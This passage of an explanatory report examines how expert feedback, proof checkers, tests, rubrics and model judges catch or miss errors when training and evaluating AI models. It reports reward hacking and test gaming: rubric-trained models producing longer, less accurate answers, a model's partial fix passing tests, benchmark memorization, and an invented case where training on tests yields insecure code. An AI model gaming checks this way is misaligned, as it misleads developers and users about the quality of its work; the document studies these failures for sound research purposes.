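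REALM also estimates expertise poorly when there are only two options, the usual format for preference data. On the physical common sense task, with one rater per question, it gave the 90% rater an expertise of just 0.28, though it still ranked that rater first. The experiments covered only tasks with a fixed set of labels and models of up to 780 million parameters, which are very small by current standards.

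### The surprisingly popular answer

A lone expert often knows that most people will get a question wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to use this knowledge to find the right answer without identifying the expert. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The method then chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

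One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted on average, so the rule chose it.

Prelec and colleagues explain this with two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it were not, and 90% would say so if it were. People know these figures but not which world they live in, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, which is lower than they predicted, so the answer "yes" must be wrong.

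The rule always selects the answer best supported by the available evidence if the panel is large and its members share the same background knowledge, understand how the vote would split in each possible world, reason correctly from their own evidence and answer honestly. It can still pick a wrong answer if the evidence is misleading.

Confidence ratings can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two-thirds of people vote yes. On both, the yes voters are 67% confident and the no voters 83%. The right answer is no to one question and yes to the other, so no formula based only on votes and confidence could get both right.

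Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors. On general knowledge questions answered by workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the reduction was only 14%. In that study, most of the average predictions were close to an even split, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

In the voting example, 40.5% of raters choose the right answer. Suppose those who choose the wrong answer expect 25% of raters to disagree with them, and those who choose the right one expect 35% to agree. The average prediction for the right answer is then 29%, so the rule selects the right answer. But if everyone expects 60% of raters to agree with them, the average prediction is 48%, and the rule selects the majority's wrong answer.

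The second case is a real risk because experts cast only 22% of the votes for the right answer in this example. The rest come from non-experts, who may not realize they hold the minority view. The rule works better for questions like the Philadelphia one, where people who know the answer can also guess why others get it wrong.

The extra predictions would also slow raters down. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that the rule does worse than a majority vote when the voters are language models, so developers can't simply use models as the panel.

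### Matching questions to raters

A single score per person misses most of what expertise contributes. Suppose the specialist questions from the voting example make up a tenth of a dataset, and everyone is right 80% of the time on the rest. Overall, the experts are right 81% of the time and the non-experts 75.5%. When raters err independently, the best weight for a rater with accuracy *a* is ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), or 1.45 for the experts and 1.13 for the non-experts. Even with perfect estimates of overall accuracy, an expert's vote would count only 1.3 times as much as a non-expert's, when it should count 3.4 times as much on the specialist questions.

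Developers can avoid this by sending each question to someone who knows the subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) tested the idea in *The Expertise Problem* with four simulated teachers, who trained a simulated body to walk and a cart to balance a pole. The teachers compared pairs of short movement clips, and a reward model learned from their choices. Each teacher specialised in a certain range of movements, where they usually preferred the better clip. Outside that range, their choices became closer to random.

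The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation.

| Method | Walking | Balancing a pole |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | 259 ± 186 | 396 ± 338 |
| Best teacher for each comparison | 890 ± 95 | 756 ± 334 |
| Best teacher, pairs of similar clips | 950 ± 21 | 580 ± 262 |
| Best teacher, pairs chosen for both similarity and uncertainty | 939 ± 71 | 794 ± 196 |

In the walking task, choosing the best teacher more than tripled the reward, and the increase was large compared with the variation between runs. The pole results varied too much for five runs to be convincing.

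The researchers gave the algorithm each teacher's exact reliability on every comparison, which they acknowledge would be impossible with real people. The 890 therefore shows how much a developer could gain from knowing perfectly who is good at what. The simulated teachers were never worse than random, so the experiment measures the harm from diluting expert judgement with noise but not the harm from errors that non-experts share.

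Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried pairs of similar clips because nobody can judge a pair well when each clip falls within a different teacher's speciality. The same could happen with text when one answer treats a problem as medical and the other as legal.

Ghiasvand and colleagues recovered some of the accuracy lost to unreliable labels without knowing who the experts were. In one experiment, they combined three sets of questions and simulated three raters, each 90% accurate on one set and 10% accurate on the other two. Their method learned each rater's expertise on each set, though it needed to know which set each question came from. The largest model reached 61.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 54.9% when it trained on all the labels equally and 64.8% when it trained on the correct answers.

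Matching can also make much better use of the same experts. Suppose experts can provide a tenth of all votes in the dataset above. If the developer spreads them evenly, they cast 10% of the votes on each question, and non-experts outvote them on the specialist ones. If the developer sends them only the specialist questions, which are also a tenth of the total, they can cast every vote on those. The right answer then gets 90% of the votes instead of 40.5%, with no extra expert time.

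The developer still needs a way to recognise which questions require specialist knowledge. A request for help with a headache can seem to need only common sense until the user mentions another medicine. The developer could let raters skip questions they don't understand, but people with a false belief about a subject are the least likely to skip it.

### Cost, scarcity and experts' own mistakes

Hartmann paid crowd workers £15 an hour, which is high for Prolific but far below the $150 or more that specialists can earn. It makes little sense to pay the specialist rate for questions that anyone can judge. Some work may no longer need many people, since the language model Kimi K3 was 94.5% accurate on Hartmann's task and only one of the 73 people did better.

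Scarcity also makes experts harder to identify. In Huang and colleagues' data, most of the raters with the lowest estimated reliability had judged too few comparisons to be scored properly. A consultant who has time for only a dozen comparisons could get a low estimate for the same reason. A common remedy is partial pooling, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of all raters. *PEBS* (2026) uses it to correct for differences in how raters use a scoring scale. But if most raters are non-experts, partial pooling would pull a rare expert's estimate towards theirs.

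Giving experts more weight also gives their mistakes more weight. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to estimate the price of twentieth-century works. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that assumption again for every panel member. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price with only about 25% of the votes.

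Experts also leave things out. The dietitians and mathematics teachers who wrote criteria for chatbot answers put less emphasis than lay users on short answers, plain summaries and diagrams. If a developer multiplied their votes by ten, the model might become more accurate but harder to follow. Coyne's method of asking different raters separate questions would avoid this.

### Questions of taste

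All of these methods treat disagreement as a sign that someone is wrong. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a true preference, although they describe it as a statistical summary and don't claim that there is a single objectively correct answer. A rater with unusual tastes, such as one who likes blunt answers in a pool that prefers gentle ones, will still get a low reliability score, however carefully they vote.

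Giving every rater equal weight doesn't solve this either. *PEBS* points out that a reward model trained on pooled scores fits an average rater who may not match any real person. If half the raters want two sentences and half want two pages, a one-page answer could disappoint them all. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) allows each rater to have a separate reward function, which makes combining the functions a problem of collective choice. Ghiasvand and colleagues distinguish their own method, which tries to recover a correct label, from jury learning, in which the developer decides whose views a model should reflect and in what proportions.

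On questions of preference, expertise alone doesn't entitle someone to a greater say. An oncologist may know better than a patient which treatment works, but not how much detail the patient wants. If the oncologist argues that a certain tone leads patients to stop taking their medicine, that is a claim about consequences, and evidence could justify giving it more weight. A developer might also defer to experts when users want work that meets a professional standard, as people drafting contracts probably do. Otherwise, the oncologist's preference for a formal tone should count no more than anyone else's.

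## Checking answers instead of judging them

Weighting votes by expertise works only if the developer can tell who the experts are. On some tasks, the developer doesn't need anyone's opinion. For example, people can run a sorting program and see whether it sorts a list correctly, even if they can't follow the code. Feedback based on a check like this is verification-backed, and several kinds of check can provide it.

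| Check | What happens | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A computer runs the model's program and compares the results with the right ones | Inputs and correct results |
| Reference answer | Software compares the model's final answer with a stored one | The correct answer |
| Proof checker | Software confirms that each step of a proof follows from what came before | A formal statement of the theorem |
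| Later outcome | Someone records what happened after a person acted on the answer | A measure of success, and time |

### From a check to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call training on such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and describe it as highly effective in mathematics and coding. In the simplest version, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward with the average for the group:

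$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an *A* of about 1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from the question.

A reliable check would give a 0 to the polished wrong answer in the earlier voting example, however well written it was. But if the stored reference answer is wrong, training rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up.

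Checks also differ in how much of an answer they examine. A reference answer covers only the result, so a model can pass with faulty reasoning or by guessing, which works a quarter of the time on a question with four options. Tests cover only the inputs someone chose, but they can cover far more than a person would try by hand. For example, Wen and colleagues found that a program passed every test their evaluators wrote but failed most of its full test set.

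A higher score after training doesn't always show that the model learned anything from the check. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier research in which scores rose substantially even when the rewards were spurious.

### What a proof checker guarantees

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions, and operators, which move the points of such a space linearly. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed a bounded operator that doesn't, so the answer is no.

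The release includes a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It checks every line in the same way, including lines a referee might skim because they look right. Two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite result, that every such operator has an invariant subspace, so both must contain an error.

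Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives another example of what human readers can miss. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code were later retracted because of a sign error.

Kernels can have faults too, and developers found one in Lean's kernel in 2026. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site's auditors guarded against this. They rebuilt Anthropic's proof in isolation and ran it through three checkers, written in C++, Rust and Lean, because separately written programs are less likely to share a fault. All three accepted it. The auditors also traced the 55,855 definitions and results behind the proof and found that the only axioms were Lean's three standard ones, and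 that there were none of the placeholders that let an unfinished proof compile.

The auditors also confirmed that a checker could reject a proof. When they removed a necessary axiom from the Rust program's list of permitted axioms, the program rejected the proof. Wu's personal assistant had no such safeguard, so checks that ran no code counted as passes.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

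A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians cared about. In the invariant subspace problem, the words "Hilbert" and "closed" matter a great deal. Mathematicians had already found operators without invariant subspaces in the 1980s, but on the broader class of Banach spaces. A Lean proof about Banach spaces would have been valid, but it would have repeated a known result.

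The problem is easy if the invariant subspace need not be closed. Applying the operator *T* repeatedly to any nonzero point *x* gives *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on. The finite combinations of these points form a subspace that *T* maps into itself and that is too small to fill the whole space, so every operator has an invariant subspace. Go Check Yourself confirmed that Anthropic's statement used Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces. When the auditors deleted the closedness condition, the proof no longer compiled.

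Xena shows how easily a plausible statement can go wrong, with what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall\, a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still compile it, because a false statement can be well formed. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the writer had required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would meet the conditions, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

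Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Someone who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

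Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the statement. When the Xena post appeared in November 2026, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The strongest evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof had compiled, presumably because a list containing a wrongly defined group would be false and so impossible to prove.

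Expertise is therefore needed to check the theorem's statement rather than its proof. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody needs to read all 13 million lines if the code compiles, although the compilation described in the Xena post was possible only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores. But someone who knows both Lean and number theory still has to read the statement.

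### Tests that reject correct solutions

Software tests depend on whoever writes them in the same way. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks released in 2023, takes each task from a problem that someone reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. Its solution has to pass tests that failed before the fix and tests that check whether the rest of the program still works.

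Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks in 2024, with three engineers on each. OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then used widely to compare models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports on a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

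| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details that a correct solution need not have | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions |
| Tests too wide: they require work that the task doesn't describe | 18.8% | The original fix dealt with three problems, but the task describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

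The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model often failed. That is still 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Models could still pass unfair tests if the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a setting with that name. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, so a higher score could reflect memorization rather than programming ability. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the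 benchmark.

The engineers in the first review were also experts, and they had approved all of these tests. The second review had more people on each task, and they knew that a capable model kept failing it. The difference between the reviews may have come more from time and suspicion than from knowledge, as with the scientists and translators who found more errors on a second look.

### Passing the tests and merging the code

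A solution can also pass fair tests and still be unacceptable. To study this, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 changes written by AI. Maintainers look after open-source projects and decide whether to merge proposed changes into them. The four did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

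The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. About half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

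Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem at all, which means wrong solutions had passed the tests.

METR also had maintainers review a small number of changes that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected change for only one of 27 problems. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would reject a correct solution if someone submitted one, while METR's maintainers reviewed what models had actually submitted, most of which was wrong anyway.

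METR does not conclude that models cannot write acceptable code, because the models had only one attempt, while human programmers can usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Cognition tried to turn maintainers' judgement into checks. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files a model may change, or run the model's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail. A language model grades qualities such as readability. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would require for merging.

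In one task, the model had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends its messages, only the first line of each long warning would go to the new place. The maintainer had foreseen this and written a criterion against it.

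The maintainers also tested their criteria. Each one tried to pass with a bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then wrote a good but unusual solution to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject it. This addresses both faults that OpenAI and METR found, but how well it works depends on how inventive the maintainer is.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more criteria that can block a merge. Many of these criteria test thoroughness. For example, if a prompt reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the model should fix both.

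| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These five models were within about 10 points of one another on the earlier version but are up to 28 points apart on the new one. The stricter criteria may have exposed weaknesses that the old ones did not, but the tasks changed as well, so the two effects can't be separated using the scores. Cognition also kept the original version's tasks private so that models could not train on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. The research group Epoch AI labels the previous version "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*.

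Maintainers can also be wrong to merge a change. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because reviewers had found cases that the accepted change handled badly. During one automated audit, an AI agent found a security hole in code that a project had already merged, and Cognition's staff confirmed it and told the maintainers.

### Criteria written by physicians

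Most medical answers can't be checked by running a test or matching a single stored answer, but developers can ask experts to write a rubric for a grader to follow. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known example. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark in Chinese, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds points for something the answer should do or subtracts them for something it should not. A language model then checks which criteria an answer meets.

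Physicians sometimes disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of 34 widely applicable criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Overall, physicians marked 77% of cases as meeting the criterion, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time. The criteria therefore produced more agreement than chance would, but left much of the decision to the individual physician.

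About 82% of the variation in the physicians' judgements depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as how strict they were, for only 2.4%. Physicians mostly agreed about answers that were clearly good or bad and split over those in between. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the researchers used the same votes to measure an answer's quality.

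Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. This suggests that rubric writers can reduce disagreement by supplying details such as the patient's age, but these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

Physicians did not disagree less when judging cases in their own specialty, although we would expect them to if specialist knowledge helped. However, Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, and they describe this as a weak test that could have missed a real effect.

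### What a rubric cannot score

To use a rubric in training, developers convert it into a single reward. Mahmoud and colleagues use the formula

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where *w*ₖ is the number of points for criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the answer does what the criterion describes and 0 if it doesn't.

An invented rubric for a question about chest pain gives an answer 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about medicines and 2 for using plain language. It subtracts 5 for advising the user to wait. Scores can therefore range from −5 to 10, and the reward rescales them to between 0 and 1. One answer meets all three positive criteria and doesn't advise waiting, but it also recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug. Its reward is (10 + 5)/15, or 1. Another answer only tells the user to call an ambulance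 and contains no mistakes. Its reward is (5 + 5)/15, or 0.67. The dangerous answer gets the higher reward because nobody wrote a criterion about the dose.

A physician reading the dangerous answer would notice the dose whether or not a rubric listed it. A rubric contains only the errors its writer anticipated, and it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer could go wrong. A physician who writes criteria in advance may leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, just as the dietitians and teachers did not think about presentation until they had read some answers.

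An average score can also hide a rare but serious failure. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that models' scores on HealthBench had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was still a third lower than their average. *ClinConsensus* addresses a related problem, that answers can earn credit for a few easy points, by giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria.

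### Training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that rubrics can be useful in training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on part of HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 other conversations. Every version trained with question-specific rubrics scored higher than the versions trained without rubrics. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the physicians' own criteria and point values as the starting point for training. But HealthBench scores models with rubrics, so a higher score shows that a model is better at meeting criteria, not necessarily that it gives better medical advice.

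Mahmoud and colleagues measured that difference. They trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics that another system had generated. Part of the problem they found came from a weak model judge, which gave credit for criteria that stronger judges marked as unmet. They then looked at a medical model trained with a much more reliable judge. Three leading models compared its answers with those it gave before training. With the rubric, they preferred the newer answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it, they preferred the earlier answers on 78.4%.

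| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues think the way the rubrics allocated points may explain this. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on whether the content was correct or on what the answer avoided.

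A rough calculation shows why this balance matters. Suppose a longer answer meets another 10% of the criteria about what to include and fails another 50% of those about errors, measured by points. Its score changes by

$$0.902 \times 0.10 - 0.086 \times 0.50 \approx +0.05$$

so training would favour the longer answer. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight is on inclusion and 22.5% on correctness and avoidance. With those weights, the same answer would lose about 0.04. The physicians' rubrics would discourage this particular trade, but they would not discourage a milder one. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, the judges again preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained one without it.

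The evidence for the decline comes from models, since no physicians compared the answers. Bias is unlikely to explain the decline fully, because automated judges more often err by favouring long answers, and these judges preferred the shorter ones. The researchers trained each model only once and did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem.

They suggest adding criteria that penalize specific faults. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that these criteria made little difference, but it measured the results with HealthBench scores, which might not have shown an improvement in accuracy.

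### Waiting for the outcome

Real outcomes can reveal errors that nobody thought to list. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, buyers soon learned whether a product met their requirements. But most advice does not produce such clear, quick results. A patient may recover despite bad advice, and a pension plan may take thirty years to fail.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people adjust their trust in an assistant when they don't learn whether its answers were right. They did not study how developers train assistants. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor and could change their answers. The advisor was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the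 first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

The table shows how often people adopted the model's answer to the fifth question. Feedback means they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
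|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a question they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: a question they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: a question they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: a question they had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference in either experiment. The third experiment gives the clearest comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned who got feedback. In that experiment, everyone who adopted the model's final answer gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. People who had learned that the model was wrong adopted that answer 21% of the time, compared with 48% for people who had received the same bad advice without learning this.

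Feedback also made some people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Among people whose model had been right four times, 67% of those who knew this then accepted its wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who did not know. The confirmed answers had given them good reason to trust the model.

In the second experiment, people who got no feedback rated the consistently wrong model as incorrect more often than the consistently right one, but this suspicion did not change their behavior. A similar user might tell a survey that a chatbot makes mistakes and still accept its next wrong answer, leaving no sign of doubt in the usage records.

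The fourth experiment compared the model with human advisors and gave everyone feedback. Over all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with other people 65% of the time. A perfect record also increased agreement more for the model than for human advisors. On the last question, participants agreed with the model 90% of the time after it had given four right answers and 55% of the time after only two. For human advisors, the difference (51% and 45%) was not significant.

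The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong and told the model to be as persuasive as possible, so these percentages are probably higher than in ordinary use. They did not compare experts with non-experts, but in the first two experiments people were more likely to resist the model on questions where they had been more confident. This suggests that knowledge of a subject could partly make up for missing feedback.

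### Errors outside the check

Each kind of check covers some of the errors that raters miss and leaves others for people to find.

| Error | Check that can reveal it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | Reference answer | The reasoning is unsound |
| Invalid step in a proof | Proof checker | The theorem is not the intended one |
| Faulty program | Tests | It fails on inputs nobody tried, or is hard to maintain |
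| Invented source | Search of a library catalogue | The source exists but doesn't support the claim |
| Omission | Rubric | The rubric's writer left out the same point |
| Harmful advice | Later outcome | The harm comes late or has several possible causes |

There is no obvious way to check for some errors, such as the unsupported conclusions that the research agents drew in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. A checker would need a formal account of what counts as enough evidence, which researchers in most fields don't have. Also, if someone writes the checks for the wrong question, an answer to that question can pass all of them.

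Training on a partial check can make the errors it misses more common. Suppose a model has two ways of writing a program. The careful way is always secure and passes the tests 50% of the time, while the quick way is never secure and passes 75% of the time. The tests don't cover security. At first, the model uses the careful way 80% of the time, so 55% of its programs pass and 40% pass and are secure. Training rewards only passing, so it moves the model towards the quick way. If the model ends up using only the quick way, the developer will see the test failure rate fall from 45% to 25%, but none of the programs will be secure.

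These numbers are invented, but something similar happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. A fuller set of tests would have helped there, but it would catch security flaws only if someone thought to test for them.

Developers can keep a separate check out of training and watch whether its scores move with the training scores. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge, its scores rose until, or nearly until, the end, while a stronger panel's scores peaked partway through. A developer who followed the panel's scores would have known when to stop. But the panel applied the same rubric, so it could not reveal what the rubric left out. The loss of accuracy appeared only when the judges compared whole answers without the rubric. A developer with limited expert time should therefore use some of it to review answers that have already passed every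 check.

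## Models as judges and critics

Experts can't read every answer a model produces, so developers often give the work to another model. A model judge replaces the human rater, and its verdict goes straight into the preference data or the test score. A critic points out possible errors to a person, who decides whether they are real.

A model judge exposes a hidden error only if it notices the error and gives it enough weight to change the verdict. A model critic only has to mention the error, but a person then has to recognise that the criticism is right. Suppose a critic finds a real error in 70% of wrong answers and reports a nonexistent one in 30% of right answers. The table shows the results when different people decide whether to accept its criticisms. It excludes any errors those people find by themselves.

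| Who decides | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as a judge that rejects whatever it criticises | 70% | 30% |
| A non-expert who believes 60% of criticisms, true or false | 42% | 18% |
| An expert who believes 90% of true criticisms and 10% of false ones | 63% | 3% |

In this invented example, the expert removes most of the false alarms and keeps most of the real errors. The non-expert can't tell false alarms from real errors and so discards both at the same rate. Adding the non-expert raises the false approval rate from 30% to 58%.

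### Agreement with experts

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 as a judge with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group of experts read 25 requests in its own field, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo, and chose the better answer. GPT-4 and ten lay users per field judged the same pairs.

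| How often they chose the same answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts and other experts | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and lay users | 76% | 76% |

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 60% agreement is poor. The judge agreed with lay users more often than the experts agreed with each other. Telling it to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by 4 percentage points, but with only 25 requests per subject, a single request could account for that increase.

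The judge often overlooked faults that the experts described in their explanations. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected to an answer that did not warn someone with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. The judge's own explanations mostly repeated details from the request or the answer. The judge also tended to treat detailed answers as clear, while the experts worried that the detail could overwhelm a client. When the researchers told the judge to act as a psychologist, its agreement with the psychologists about clarity fell from 70% to 40%.

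GPT-4 is now several generations old, and model judges have since done better on some related tasks. Kumar and colleagues studied 200 supportive conversations in 2025 and found that language models came close to the experts' level of agreement and were more reliable than crowd workers.

### How many poor answers a judge catches

Agreement, like overall accuracy, is a weak measure when most outputs are good. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, therefore looked at the poor outputs separately. They used news summaries that three developers of summarisation systems had rated from 1 to 5, and counted a rating of 3 or less as poor. The table converts their results into false approval rates, taking the developers' ratings as correct.

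| Fault | Share of summaries with the fault | False approval rate, crowd workers | False approval rate, GPT-4 | Share of GPT-4's rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | 41% | 78% | 52% | 79% |
| Unfaithful to the article | 10% | 83% | 29% | 65% |
| Not fluent | 7% | 70% | 57% | 52% |
| Unimportant or redundant content | 21% | 83% | 31% | 44% |

GPT-4 missed fewer poor summaries than the crowd workers on every measure, and most of the other models in the study also did better than the crowd overall. But GPT-4 still approved about half of the incoherent summaries, so a developer who looked only at the summaries it rejected would have missed those failures.

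Model judges are also unusually well suited to assessing summaries, because the article is in the prompt and they can find unfaithful statements by checking the summary against it. A judge assessing dietary advice has to supply the relevant knowledge itself.

### Errors that native speakers notice

Sometimes the relevant knowledge comes from living in a place. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether model judges can find cultural and linguistic errors in stories, creative ideas and practical advice written for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. In one Indonesian story, jasmine was a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. In a story set in Bangladesh, the character was in a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Nothing in either story is false, so looking up facts would not reveal these errors.

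The researchers recruited 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the relevant country. Two of these speakers and two model judges independently marked errors in each of 1,050 responses. An error stayed in the dataset only if every native speaker who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors.

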